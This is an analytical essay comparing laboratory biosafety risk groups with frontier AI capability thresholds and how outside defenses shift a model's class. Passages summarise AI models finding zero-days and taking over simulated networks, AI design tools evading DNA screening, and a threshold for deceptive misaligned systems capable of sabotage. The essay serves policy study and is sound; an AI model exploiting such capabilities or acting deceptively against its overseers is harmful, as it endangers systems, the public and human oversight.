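| Growing more than 10 liters to infect animals through the air | High | Heightened, such as a safety cabinet and respirators | Medium |
| Similar work with a microbe that has been eradicated worldwide | Very high | Maximum containment | Medium |

The tuberculosis bacterium fits the description in the first five rows. It has a single risk group, but the initial risk of working with it ranges from very low to high. In the last row, the risk rises because the microbe no longer circulates anywhere, a change only in its surroundings. Unlike the lists of risk groups, WHO's examples have a note below them that states its assumptions about treatment.

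*Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards* (Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues, *Science*, April 2018) explained the reasons for the change while WHO was still revising the manual. The article's seven authors are the people the manual credits as its coordinator and scientific contributors, so the article is an account from inside the project, not an independent evaluation.

They mainly complained that laboratories had equated risk groups with biosafety levels and skipped their own assessments. They suspected that this had led to unnecessary construction, because microbes with few or no countermeasures, such as Ebola virus, usually went to high-containment laboratories whatever the procedure. The lack of a drug is a good reason for caution when scientists grow a virus, but a much weaker one when they test a sample after inactivating the virus in it.

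Technology had also changed since WHO published its first manual in 1983, the year the polymerase chain reaction was invented. The technique lets laboratories detect a microbe's genetic material without growing the microbe. This has made diagnostic work safer, but many standard biosafety practices did not take such methods into account.

Kojima and colleagues were especially concerned about poorer countries. Some had sought high-containment laboratories that they couldn't afford to run without outside support, and the expense could take money away from ordinary laboratories. They wrote that there was no evidence that complex containment facilities made routine diagnosis safer. They cited a review of recent laboratory infections, which attributed most of them to human factors, such as misused protective equipment and poor training, rather than to engineering failures.

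They also argued that many users had applied risk groups internationally, although WHO meant each country to set its own. Those users treated a class that depends on local circumstances as a property of the agent itself. In its 2020 manual, WHO advises against applying one country's classification in another, because the precautions could be "inadequate or excessive".

The new method doesn't rule out double counting. If a vaccine is available, the consequences of an infection look less severe, so the initial risk is lower. WHO then suggests vaccinating staff, among other measures, to reduce that risk further. WHO also lists a large susceptible population and a lack of endemicity as separate factors that make consequences worse. These overlap, so a careless assessor could count the same lack of immunity twice.

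### What laboratories lose without risk groups

Case-by-case assessments are hard to compare. WHO expects their results to "vary considerably" between laboratories and countries, which makes sense if conditions differ. But "medium risk" at one hospital may then differ from "medium risk" at another. By contrast, "Group 3" on NIH's list refers to the same microbes at every institution that uses the list, and a new employee or a visiting inspector can understand it at once.

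Risk groups are also useful in law, because a rule needs a clear trigger. According to NIH's *4.1.27 Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the Guidelines cover all research on engineered DNA and RNA at any organization that receives NIH support for such work, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. The risk group determines many of the requirements. Under the NIH text of 1996, for example, scientists could put DNA from a group 3 virus into harmless bacteria at biosafety level 2. For a group 4 virus, they had to work at level 4 unless they first showed that they were using only a permanently defective part of its genome.

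An inspector can check fairly easily whether a laboratory followed that rule, but it's much harder to check whether the laboratory was right to call the consequences of an accident "moderate". WHO also lets each organization decide how much risk is acceptable, within the limits of national law, even though its neighbors would bear some of that risk. WHO says an organization must not accept more risk merely to avoid paying for protection, but without national oversight, the organization would be enforcing this requirement on itself.

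The approach also requires laboratories to assess risk well, which many cannot do. Kojima and colleagues listed inadequate risk assessments and disregard for them among the human factors behind laboratory infections. A laboratory that assesses risks badly may be safer with a default based on the risk group, even if the default is sometimes too strict. WHO's core requirements set a minimum for every laboratory, but each laboratory still has to recognize when it needs more.

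WHO kept risk groups as an option for national regulators. The last chapter of its 2020 manual describes three ways to regulate laboratories: by the type of work, by a list of microbes, or by risk group. Many countries combine them. The manual keeps the 2004 risk group definitions in a footnote. Kojima and colleagues also accepted that risk groups may be useful to national regulators. They recommended putting specific precautions in guidelines or standards, which are more flexible than legislation. WHO has continued to prefer case-by-case assessment. The Microbiologist reports that its later guidance on laboratory biosecurity, which deals with theft and misuse, also encourages a risk-based approach.

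It seems a reasonable compromise to use a national risk group to trigger legal duties and a local assessment to choose precautions, as long as the national list stays current. WHO tells laboratories to review their assessments about once a year, and sooner if a disease becomes endemic or disappears. It tells governments to review their classifications periodically, but doesn't say how often.

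## What frontier AI levels are measured against

AI developers use capability thresholds to trigger duties, much as governments use national lists of risk groups. Some thresholds depend only on what a model can do. Others compare the model with older tools or assume a certain level of defense in the wider world, and a few account for the safeguards around the model. A threshold's wording therefore determines whether a change in the model's surroundings can change its class.

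Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI uses the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising this framework, but OpenAI still applied the 2025 thresholds when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September.

### Known and novel weapons

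Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to develop and deploy a novel weapon for which the team would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and it suggests that there are hundreds of these world-leading specialists.

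Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. But the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could greatly help such a team without being able to replace a leading specialist.

OpenAI also separates known threats from novel ones. It rates a model High if the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It rates a model Critical if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if the model, once connected to laboratory equipment, could carry out the whole process of making a dangerous biological agent without human help.

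Novelty may partly stand in here for a lack of countermeasures, which separates risk group 4 from risk group 3. Vaccines, drugs and doctors who can recognize the disease may already exist for a known pathogen, but probably not for a new one. OpenAI comes close to giving this reason when it writes that, at the Critical level, a novel agent could kill millions of people, "with few available societal safeguards".

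However, that phrase is in OpenAI's explanation of the threshold, not in the threshold itself. Novelty is also an imperfect substitute for a treatment clause. A pathogen can be novel even if an existing vaccine stops it, and smallpox is a known threat even though few people are now immune.

OpenAI's example of a sufficiently dangerous weapon is one comparable to a novel "CDC Class A" agent, meaning Category A in the CDC's ranking of possible biological weapons. OpenAI summarizes the class as having high mortality and spreading easily. But the CDC's list includes anthrax, which hardly ever passes between people and which NIH puts in risk group 2. The CDC ranks agents by what they could do in a deliberate attack, and considers whether they would require special public health preparations. OpenAI's threshold therefore depends partly on another classification with its own reference conditions.

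### The tools an attacker already has

Anthropic's 2023 baseline of search engines and textbooks shifted as those tools improved. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tied some of their thresholds to a date. OpenAI measures a novice's uplift against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its CB-2 threshold that what a team could "otherwise" do means, for example, what it could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

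OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's is those available in 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so OpenAI's baseline excludes modern chatbots, while Anthropic's includes GPT-4 and Claude 2. A model that adds a lot to the 2021 tools might add much less to the 2023 ones.

Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. Suppose a novice can complete two of the ten steps in a procedure with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models adds one step. The fifth model adds one step compared with its predecessor but five compared with the tools of 2021, so the novice can now complete seven. A developer that compared each new model only with the last one might never see an increase large enough to trigger stronger safeguards.

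A baseline fixed at 2021 goes out of date, as a dated list of medicines would in biology. Anyone planning an attack in 2026 can also use tools released since 2021, so each year the comparison becomes a poorer measure of the difference a new model makes. It measures how much help AI has added since 2021, not the marginal risk of one more release.

"Significantly help" in CB-1 implies a comparison, but Anthropic doesn't say with what, or give a date for it. On a literal reading, a new model might not reach CB-1 if free models already gave novices the same help. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, since a footnote gives a date for the neighboring threshold, CB-2, but that footnote doesn't apply to CB-1.

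OpenAI also uses a baseline when it decides which areas of capability to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people cannot "currently" cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools "available as of 2021" as an example, but 2021 was already four years past when it published the framework. If a laboratory device that went on sale in 2027 let novices make a weapon without AI, the harm would still be net new compared with what people could do in 2021, but not compared with what they could do in 2027.

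OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 reserves its highest class for models that would "uniquely enable" a route to a catastrophic outcome. This baseline is very demanding, because a model is not unique if even one alternative exists. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day. On a literal reading, neither model uniquely enables anything, although the world has become much more dangerous. Meta presumably did not intend this, but it could have ruled it out by comparing models with what was available on a fixed date.

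A baseline clause is more like the endemicity factor in biosafety than like the treatment clause. A model adds little where attackers already have equally good tools, but those tools don't protect the victims. A treatment clause concerns what defenders can do about the harm, which doesn't necessarily depend on how many ways there are to cause it.

### Defenses against the harm

OpenAI comes closest to a treatment clause in another of its five criteria, which requires a harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable". This means that people feel its effects immediately, or that the effects are inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy them. A slow-developing harm that defenders can stop in time doesn't qualify.

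An engineered epidemic would take weeks to spread. If governments could make and distribute a vaccine in that time, most of the harm would be neither immediate nor inevitable, so the epidemic would arguably not meet the criterion. A nerve agent kills within minutes, and later treatment would not help most victims. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons as a single category, so chemical weapons alone could keep the whole category tracked, however good vaccines became.

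NIH's treatment clause can affect the risk group of one pathogen, while OpenAI uses its criterion to choose which categories to track. The High and Critical thresholds for biology don't repeat the criterion. A better vaccine could therefore lead OpenAI to stop tracking biology, but could not move a model from Critical to High through this criterion.

Defenses can also affect an AI model's class by making the harm less severe, as they do for rabies virus. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If treatment kept the harm from every plausible attack below that level, the category would also fail OpenAI's severity criterion.

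For CB-2, Anthropic specifies weapons that could have consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. COVID-19 did so much damage in large part because at first almost nobody was immune and no vaccine existed. A virus that could have done as much damage in 2020 might do much less in a country with rapid vaccine production and good ventilation. So CB-2 implicitly depends on what treatment is available, although Anthropic doesn't mention treatment and may not have intended this.

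Prevention affects CB-2 more directly. Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons. Suppose every company selling synthetic DNA screened its orders so well that materials became harder to get than expertise. The model could still replace the specialist, but expertise would no longer be the primary barrier, and the team could no longer complete the weapon. The model would then fall outside the threshold as written.

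OpenAI's handling of nuclear weapons also shows that barriers outside the model can affect its classification. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked categories to a list of areas that need more research. It mentioned the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and specialized equipment, and the legal controls on information and equipment. Its stated reason for the move was that these obstacles prevent anyone from fully studying nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

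Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the levels for biological, chemical and similar weapons and for cyberattacks depended on whether a model's help to attackers would add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm combines the likelihood of an attack with its consequences. It falls when defenders reduce either one, including by treating victims, so the levels would not need a separate clause about treatment.

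Levels defined by harm are difficult to apply because someone has to estimate the harm. An evaluator can test whether a model gives correct advice about a laboratory procedure, but whether that advice would lead to a severe attack depends on the attackers, the police and the hospitals. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every test result and still put the model at different levels. A fixed set of attack scenarios would reduce this disagreement, but the developer would have to update the scenarios as defenses changed.

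### Hardened targets and the rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds refer directly to defenses. A model is rated High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Hardened targets are systems whose owners have taken steps to make them difficult to break into.

A model is Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in many hardened, critical systems and write working attacks that use them, all without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

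OpenAI doesn't say how well protected a hardened target must be, or as of what date. If the standard rises as security improves, a model that could break into leading browsers in 2026 might fail against those of 2028, even if the model hadn't changed. Whether a flaw is a "zero-day" also depends on what the software's makers know, because it stops being one when they learn of it. A model could therefore stop meeting the cyber thresholds because its targets changed, like the key that loses its power to open a door when someone changes the lock.

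OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for the first time in 2026. On August 7, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that its model Astra had reached the threshold. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold.

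Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack.

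Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in well-protected software. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do so in "many" critical systems, since the published examples concern browser software and one operating system. The experts may also have guided some of the work, and the post doesn't say how much. OpenAI may have had further evidence, and its framework allows holistic judgment when test results are inconclusive. A cautious rating was reasonable, because missing a Critical model would be worse than overrating a High one.

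Astra's Critical rating didn't depend on what other tools attackers had. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol to show how much it had improved, but that comparison is not part of the Critical threshold. If a competitor had released an equally capable model in August, Astra would still have qualified.

More secure software could change Astra's rating. OpenAI said it was reporting the two zero-days in V8 to its maintainers. If defenders used Astra to find and fix flaws on a large scale, there might eventually be no serious flaws left that it could find. Astra would then no longer meet the zero-day condition, although it might still meet the one about new kinds of attacks.

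OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a current "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a possibly temporary advantage. OpenAI's framework also mentions the balance between offense and defense, but only to explain why a High model is dangerous. A shift in that balance would change a model's rating only if the targets became too hard for the model to attack.

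### The developer's own safeguards

OpenAI doesn't lower a model's rating to account for its own safeguards. To find out what a capable attacker could get the model to do, it tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and gives that version the best software then available for carrying out long tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra was still rated Critical when OpenAI released it on September 3. By then the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI counted these measures when it decided Astra was safe enough to release, but not when it rated the model. Similarly, Ebola virus stays in group 4 however well a laboratory contains it.

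This separation avoids the double counting that can happen with vaccines in biosafety, because OpenAI counts its safeguards only when it decides whether to release the model. It also considers the risk from other developers' models at that point. Those models haven't already reduced the uplift used for the rating, because OpenAI's baseline for novices stops at 2021.

OpenAI measures uplift by comparing a novice who has the model and today's software with a novice who has only the tools of 2021. Later software can increase the measured uplift by making the model more useful, while the 2021 baseline stays fixed. OpenAI therefore treats any one test as a lower bound on what people might eventually do with the model.

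Google DeepMind also defined its levels by the risk a model might pose without mitigations. Meta took mitigations into account for its highest class. A model belonged there only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. The same model could therefore be in the highest class if Meta planned to publish its weights, but in a lower one if Meta kept them on its own servers behind effective safeguards.

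One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on safeguards in a less obvious way. It concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act independently and deceptively. Such a system must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that would permanently raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

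Anthropic accurately heads this column of its table "Capability or usage threshold". A model might cross the threshold if Anthropic used it to write the company's security software and train the next model, but the same model would not cross it if Anthropic only let it answer questions in an isolated chat window. A developer can therefore bring a model below this threshold by restricting the model's access.

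Anthropic now considers the lists of required controls in its earlier ASLs "overly rigid" for future models, and instead describes what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk. It still uses "ASL" for its current protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections at both weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, whatever its competitors do. Those protections affect the remaining risk that Anthropic assesses in its regular Risk Reports, but not whether a model has reached either threshold.

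### AI research and human ability

OpenAI and Anthropic also have thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research, with human researchers as the baseline. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can outperform human research scientists, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

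Anthropic's version depends more on outside conditions. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A fall in the price of computing or a rise in salaries could therefore push a model across the threshold.

Alternatively, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would expect, and twice as fast as any sustained pace before AI contributed much, with automation a plausible cause. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve by a factor of 3 in a normal year. Together they give

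3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective computing power.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Suppose a chip shortage would slow progress to a factor of 3 per year without AI tools, and the tools double this rate. Two years of progress would then fit into one, giving a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 per year, the same as before the shortage. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not consider the threshold crossed in a case like this. With plentiful chips, the same tools might have raised progress from a factor of 9 to 81 per year and crossed the threshold. Identical models could therefore be classed differently depending on the chip supply.

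Neither company's research thresholds include a clause about treatment. The closest equivalent would be better oversight, which would let people notice and correct dangerous changes even when research moved quickly. OpenAI mentions the limits of its "current oversight practices" in explaining the Critical level, but better oversight would not change the rating.

OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on November 30 the company called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. These limits could change as safeguards improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior.

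The company suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text. If everyone used the same text, a given model would always get the same score, whatever tools or defenses existed elsewhere. Perplexity would then be much like the LD50 of a poison, which is measured under fixed conditions. The limit could move while the score stayed the same, so it would be clear whether a model's status had changed because of the model or because of its surroundings. This is still only a proposal, and perplexity is a poor guide to which harms a model could cause.

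### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this category relative to other models, mainly by whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.

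The Code's list of sources of systemic risk includes a model's capabilities and its access to tools. It also includes the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model, the balance between offense and defense, and the vulnerability of particular groups. A developer that signs the Code must consider these sources when it identifies risks, then work out how each risk could lead to harm and estimate the probability and severity of that harm.

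The developer must also define its own risk tiers based on capabilities, and it may add other measures, including estimates of risk. A developer could therefore conclude that better defenses had made a model less risky and still leave the model in the same tier. Like NIH's 2026 draft policy, the Code lists outside factors but has no rule for how much they should count.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code. It partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI now describes its approach to the same models in two documents.

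### Which classes a better defense could lower

OpenAI and Meta have the clearest counterparts to a treatment clause, because both consider whether the harm could be remedied when they decide which dangers to cover. Anthropic has only a baseline clause for CB-2, apart from what its references to barriers and severity imply. Google DeepMind accounts for defenses as part of expected harm. The EU's Code requires developers to consider defenses but not to make their tiers depend on them.

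| Framework | Threshold | Reference conditions stated | Could a better defense lower the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1, known weapons | User with basic technical training; no dated baseline | Only if it kept users from obtaining the weapons or made them less than catastrophic |
| Anthropic | CB-2, novel weapons | Well-funded team; AI models of 2023; harm comparable to COVID-19 | Yes, if expertise stopped being the main barrier or the possible harm fell far enough |
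| Anthropic | Misaligned systems | How much people rely on the system and what it can access | Yes, including through the developer's own restrictions |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Cost of replacing staff; earlier pace of progress | No |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | Novice; tools of 2021 | Only if OpenAI stopped tracking the category |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or a model working alone; CDC Class A as a comparison | Mostly only if OpenAI stopped tracking the category |
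| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High and Critical | Hardened targets; no date | Yes, if the targets became too hard for the model |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | Researchers and pace of progress in 2024 | No |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Weapons and cyber misuse | Added expected harm; no developer safeguards | Yes, if expected harm fell far enough |
| Meta (2025) | Highest class | Existing tools; planned deployment | Yes, including through Meta's own safeguards |
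| EU Code | Tiers set by each developer | Capabilities, plus any measures the developer adds | Only if the developer includes risk estimates |

These answers follow from the wording, and a developer might not act on them. In 2023, Anthropic explicitly allowed a model to move down a level when society's defenses improved, but its 2026 policy has no such provision. OpenAI says it reviews its tracked categories periodically and when it learns significant new information, but it doesn't say what improvement in defenses would be enough to remove one.

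## How outside tools and defenses change a fixed model's hazard

The harm people could do with an AI model depends on the threshold it has reached, their materials, their practical skill and the defenses they face. A simplified example shows how to separate the model's contribution from the other factors.

Suppose a harmful project succeeds only if the people behind it learn the method, obtain the materials and carry out the plan. Without the model, their chances at these stages are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. If the stages are independent, the chance of overall success is

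0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%.

A developer then releases a model that explains the method well, which raises the chance of learning it to 0.6 and the overall chance to 6%. After that the model stays the same, but its surroundings could change in either of two ways. A new defense could cut the chance of obtaining the materials from 0.5 to 0.1. Or, with no new defense, free public tools could improve enough to give people without the model a 0.5 chance of learning the method.

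| Situation | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 2% | 6% | 3 | 4 percentage points |
| Materials become harder to get | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3 | 0.8 points |
| Public tools improve | 5% | 6% | 1.2 | 1 point |

The ratio measures how much the model helps with the stage it affects. The defense leaves the ratio at 3, because the chance of obtaining the materials is the same with and without the model and cancels out. An experiment that measures only this ratio will therefore give the same result however good the defenses are. But the ratio would fall to 1.2 if public tools improved.

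The added risk is the model's marginal risk, which matters to someone deciding whether to withhold this particular model. The defense cuts it fivefold.

The total risk is the effective hazard to the public. When public tools improve, the risk that the model adds falls from 4 percentage points to 1, but the total stays at 6%. The developer could then truthfully say that its model adds little, even though the public is no safer.

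All these figures are chances per attempt. If 100 groups try at release without the model, about two succeed. With the model and the new defense, about one does. But if the model also leads another 100 groups to try, the expected number of successes rises to 2.4, which is higher than before the model existed.

The ratio stays constant only if the model doesn't help people get past the new defense. If it also doubled their chance of doing so, from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio would rise to 6. Other tools can raise the hazard too, as when a second model helps people carry out a plan they learned from the first.

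### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind in biology mainly measured the ratio. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

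The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The trial therefore tested the models' abilities with one of the main safeguards removed.

In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. This gives no sign that the models helped, but with nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

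Some of the other results favored the AI group. About 69% of its members kept cells growing in culture, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in the sequence would be a mistake, because the same analysis estimated a ratio of only 1.3 for completing all three core tasks.

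The effect may have been modest partly because much laboratory skill is easier to pick up by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also made frequent mistakes on the DNA sequence analysis task, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

These numbers are relative to what the internet offered in mid-2025. Because the control group had no AI, it was close to the 2021 baseline that OpenAI uses for novices. To match the baseline for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, the control group would have needed AI models from 2023, and the measured uplift might have been smaller.

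Hong and colleagues also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and didn't require them to obtain materials. They therefore measured something like the first ratio in the example, which can't be converted into an added risk or a total. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since both models and users' skill at prompting them are improving.

### Screening orders for DNA

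Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an important outside defense at the stage the trial left out. Almost anyone engineering a dangerous virus would need synthetic DNA, and the companies that sell it can check who the customer is and compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences. These checks can stop a dangerous order whether the customer learned the method from a chatbot or from a textbook.

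The screening software seems fairly good and has improved. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a study of AI tools for designing proteins. Tools from around 2023 could rewrite dangerous sequences so that the software missed them, but developers have since updated the software. An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, reports that after such an update the software flagged all but roughly 3% of problematic sequences. The update made the same AI design tools much less useful for getting past the screening.

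Companies that don't screen orders are a bigger problem than flaws in screening software. The Washington Examiner reports that members of an industry consortium screen voluntarily and account for most of the world's commercial capacity. But a buyer with bad intentions can choose where to order, so the number of companies that don't screen matters more than their share of the market. According to IFP, several tests have shown that a determined buyer can still obtain hazardous sequences. Critics disputed the methods of a public study from 2025, and other tests were kept unpublished to avoid revealing weaknesses. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the evidence, but the review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also reports vulnerabilities and large differences in screening practices.

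A small calculation shows why partial coverage helps so little. Assume that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders at the companies that use it, and that buyers can't tell which companies those are. Half of the buyers who are caught are stopped for good by the police, and the other half try again. If b is the chance that screening blocks an order, the chance P that a buyer eventually succeeds is

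P = (1 − b) + 0.5 × b × P, so P = (1 − b) / (1 − 0.5b).

| Companies that screen | Chance that an order is blocked | Chance that the buyer eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 71% |
| 80% | 72% | 44% |
| All | 90% | 18% |

The first fifth of companies to adopt screening lower the buyer's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and the last fifth lower it by 26. A fivefold cut like the one in the opening example would require nearly every company to screen. If the police never stopped buyers and buyers never gave up, a buyer would eventually get an order through, whatever share of companies screened.

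IFP describes a more detailed model with the same general pattern. Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly above 50% or 60%. IFP aims for more than 80% of companies to screen. It also argues that uncertainty about who screens would deter malicious buyers, as LoJack, a hidden tracking device, deterred car thieves. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a professional thief steals many cars and will probably take one with a tracker sooner or later, whereas someone building a weapon may need only a few successful orders.

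RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) also found that benefits rise disproportionately as coverage becomes nearly complete. It estimated average net benefits of about €4.6 billion a year from mandatory screening, compared with €193 million from voluntary guidance. The RAND and IFP analyses are not fully independent. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the IFP piece, and Sentinel Bio also helped pay for RAND's study and the trial with novices. Both analyses rely on assumptions about how attackers behave. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so nobody can check those assumptions against real attacks.

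A defense like this can also weaken. In 2024, the US government required researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. An executive order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing that policy, but the government had not released a new one by June 2026. Customers could also make DNA without screening on machines in their own laboratories, unless manufacturers build checks into the machines. Either change could raise the effective hazard of an unchanged AI model.

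### A network without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can attack computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes results on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

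Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems.

AISI's test left out several defenses that real companies often have. Nobody monitored the network or tried to stop the attack, there was no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once inside, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

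Those missing defenses could make a large difference. If defenders had just a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, the chance of reaching the end undetected would be

0.95³² ≈ 0.19.

A success rate of 30% on the undefended range would then fall to about 6%. The real effect could be smaller, because a model that had to avoid detection might act more cautiously, or larger, because security teams can also fix the weaknesses an attack depends on.

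A model's hazard also depends on the attacker's resources. AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. The same model would probably do better for an attacker who could pay for more tokens.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. That improvement came from a change in the model, even though Anthropic kept the name. The simulated networks were still undefended.

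### Early access for defenders

A developer can give defenders access to a powerful model before attackers have anything similar. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched a program worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress.

The head start over other developers may have been short. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to software developers on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview, and some skeptics argue that the two models are equally good on a range of cyber benchmarks. Ten attempts are too few to show that the models are equal. OpenAI can refuse requests and close accounts, so the release didn't give attackers unrestricted use of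 the model. Even so, a competitor's release can, within weeks, shrink an advantage that depends on one company's restraint.

To find out whether early access worked, one would need to know when defenders found each serious flaw, when they fixed it and when users installed the fix, and compare those dates with the date attackers got a similar model. Neither the size of Anthropic's program nor benchmark scores can show whether it worked. OpenAI's statement that it was reporting the two browser flaws Astra found covers only the first step.

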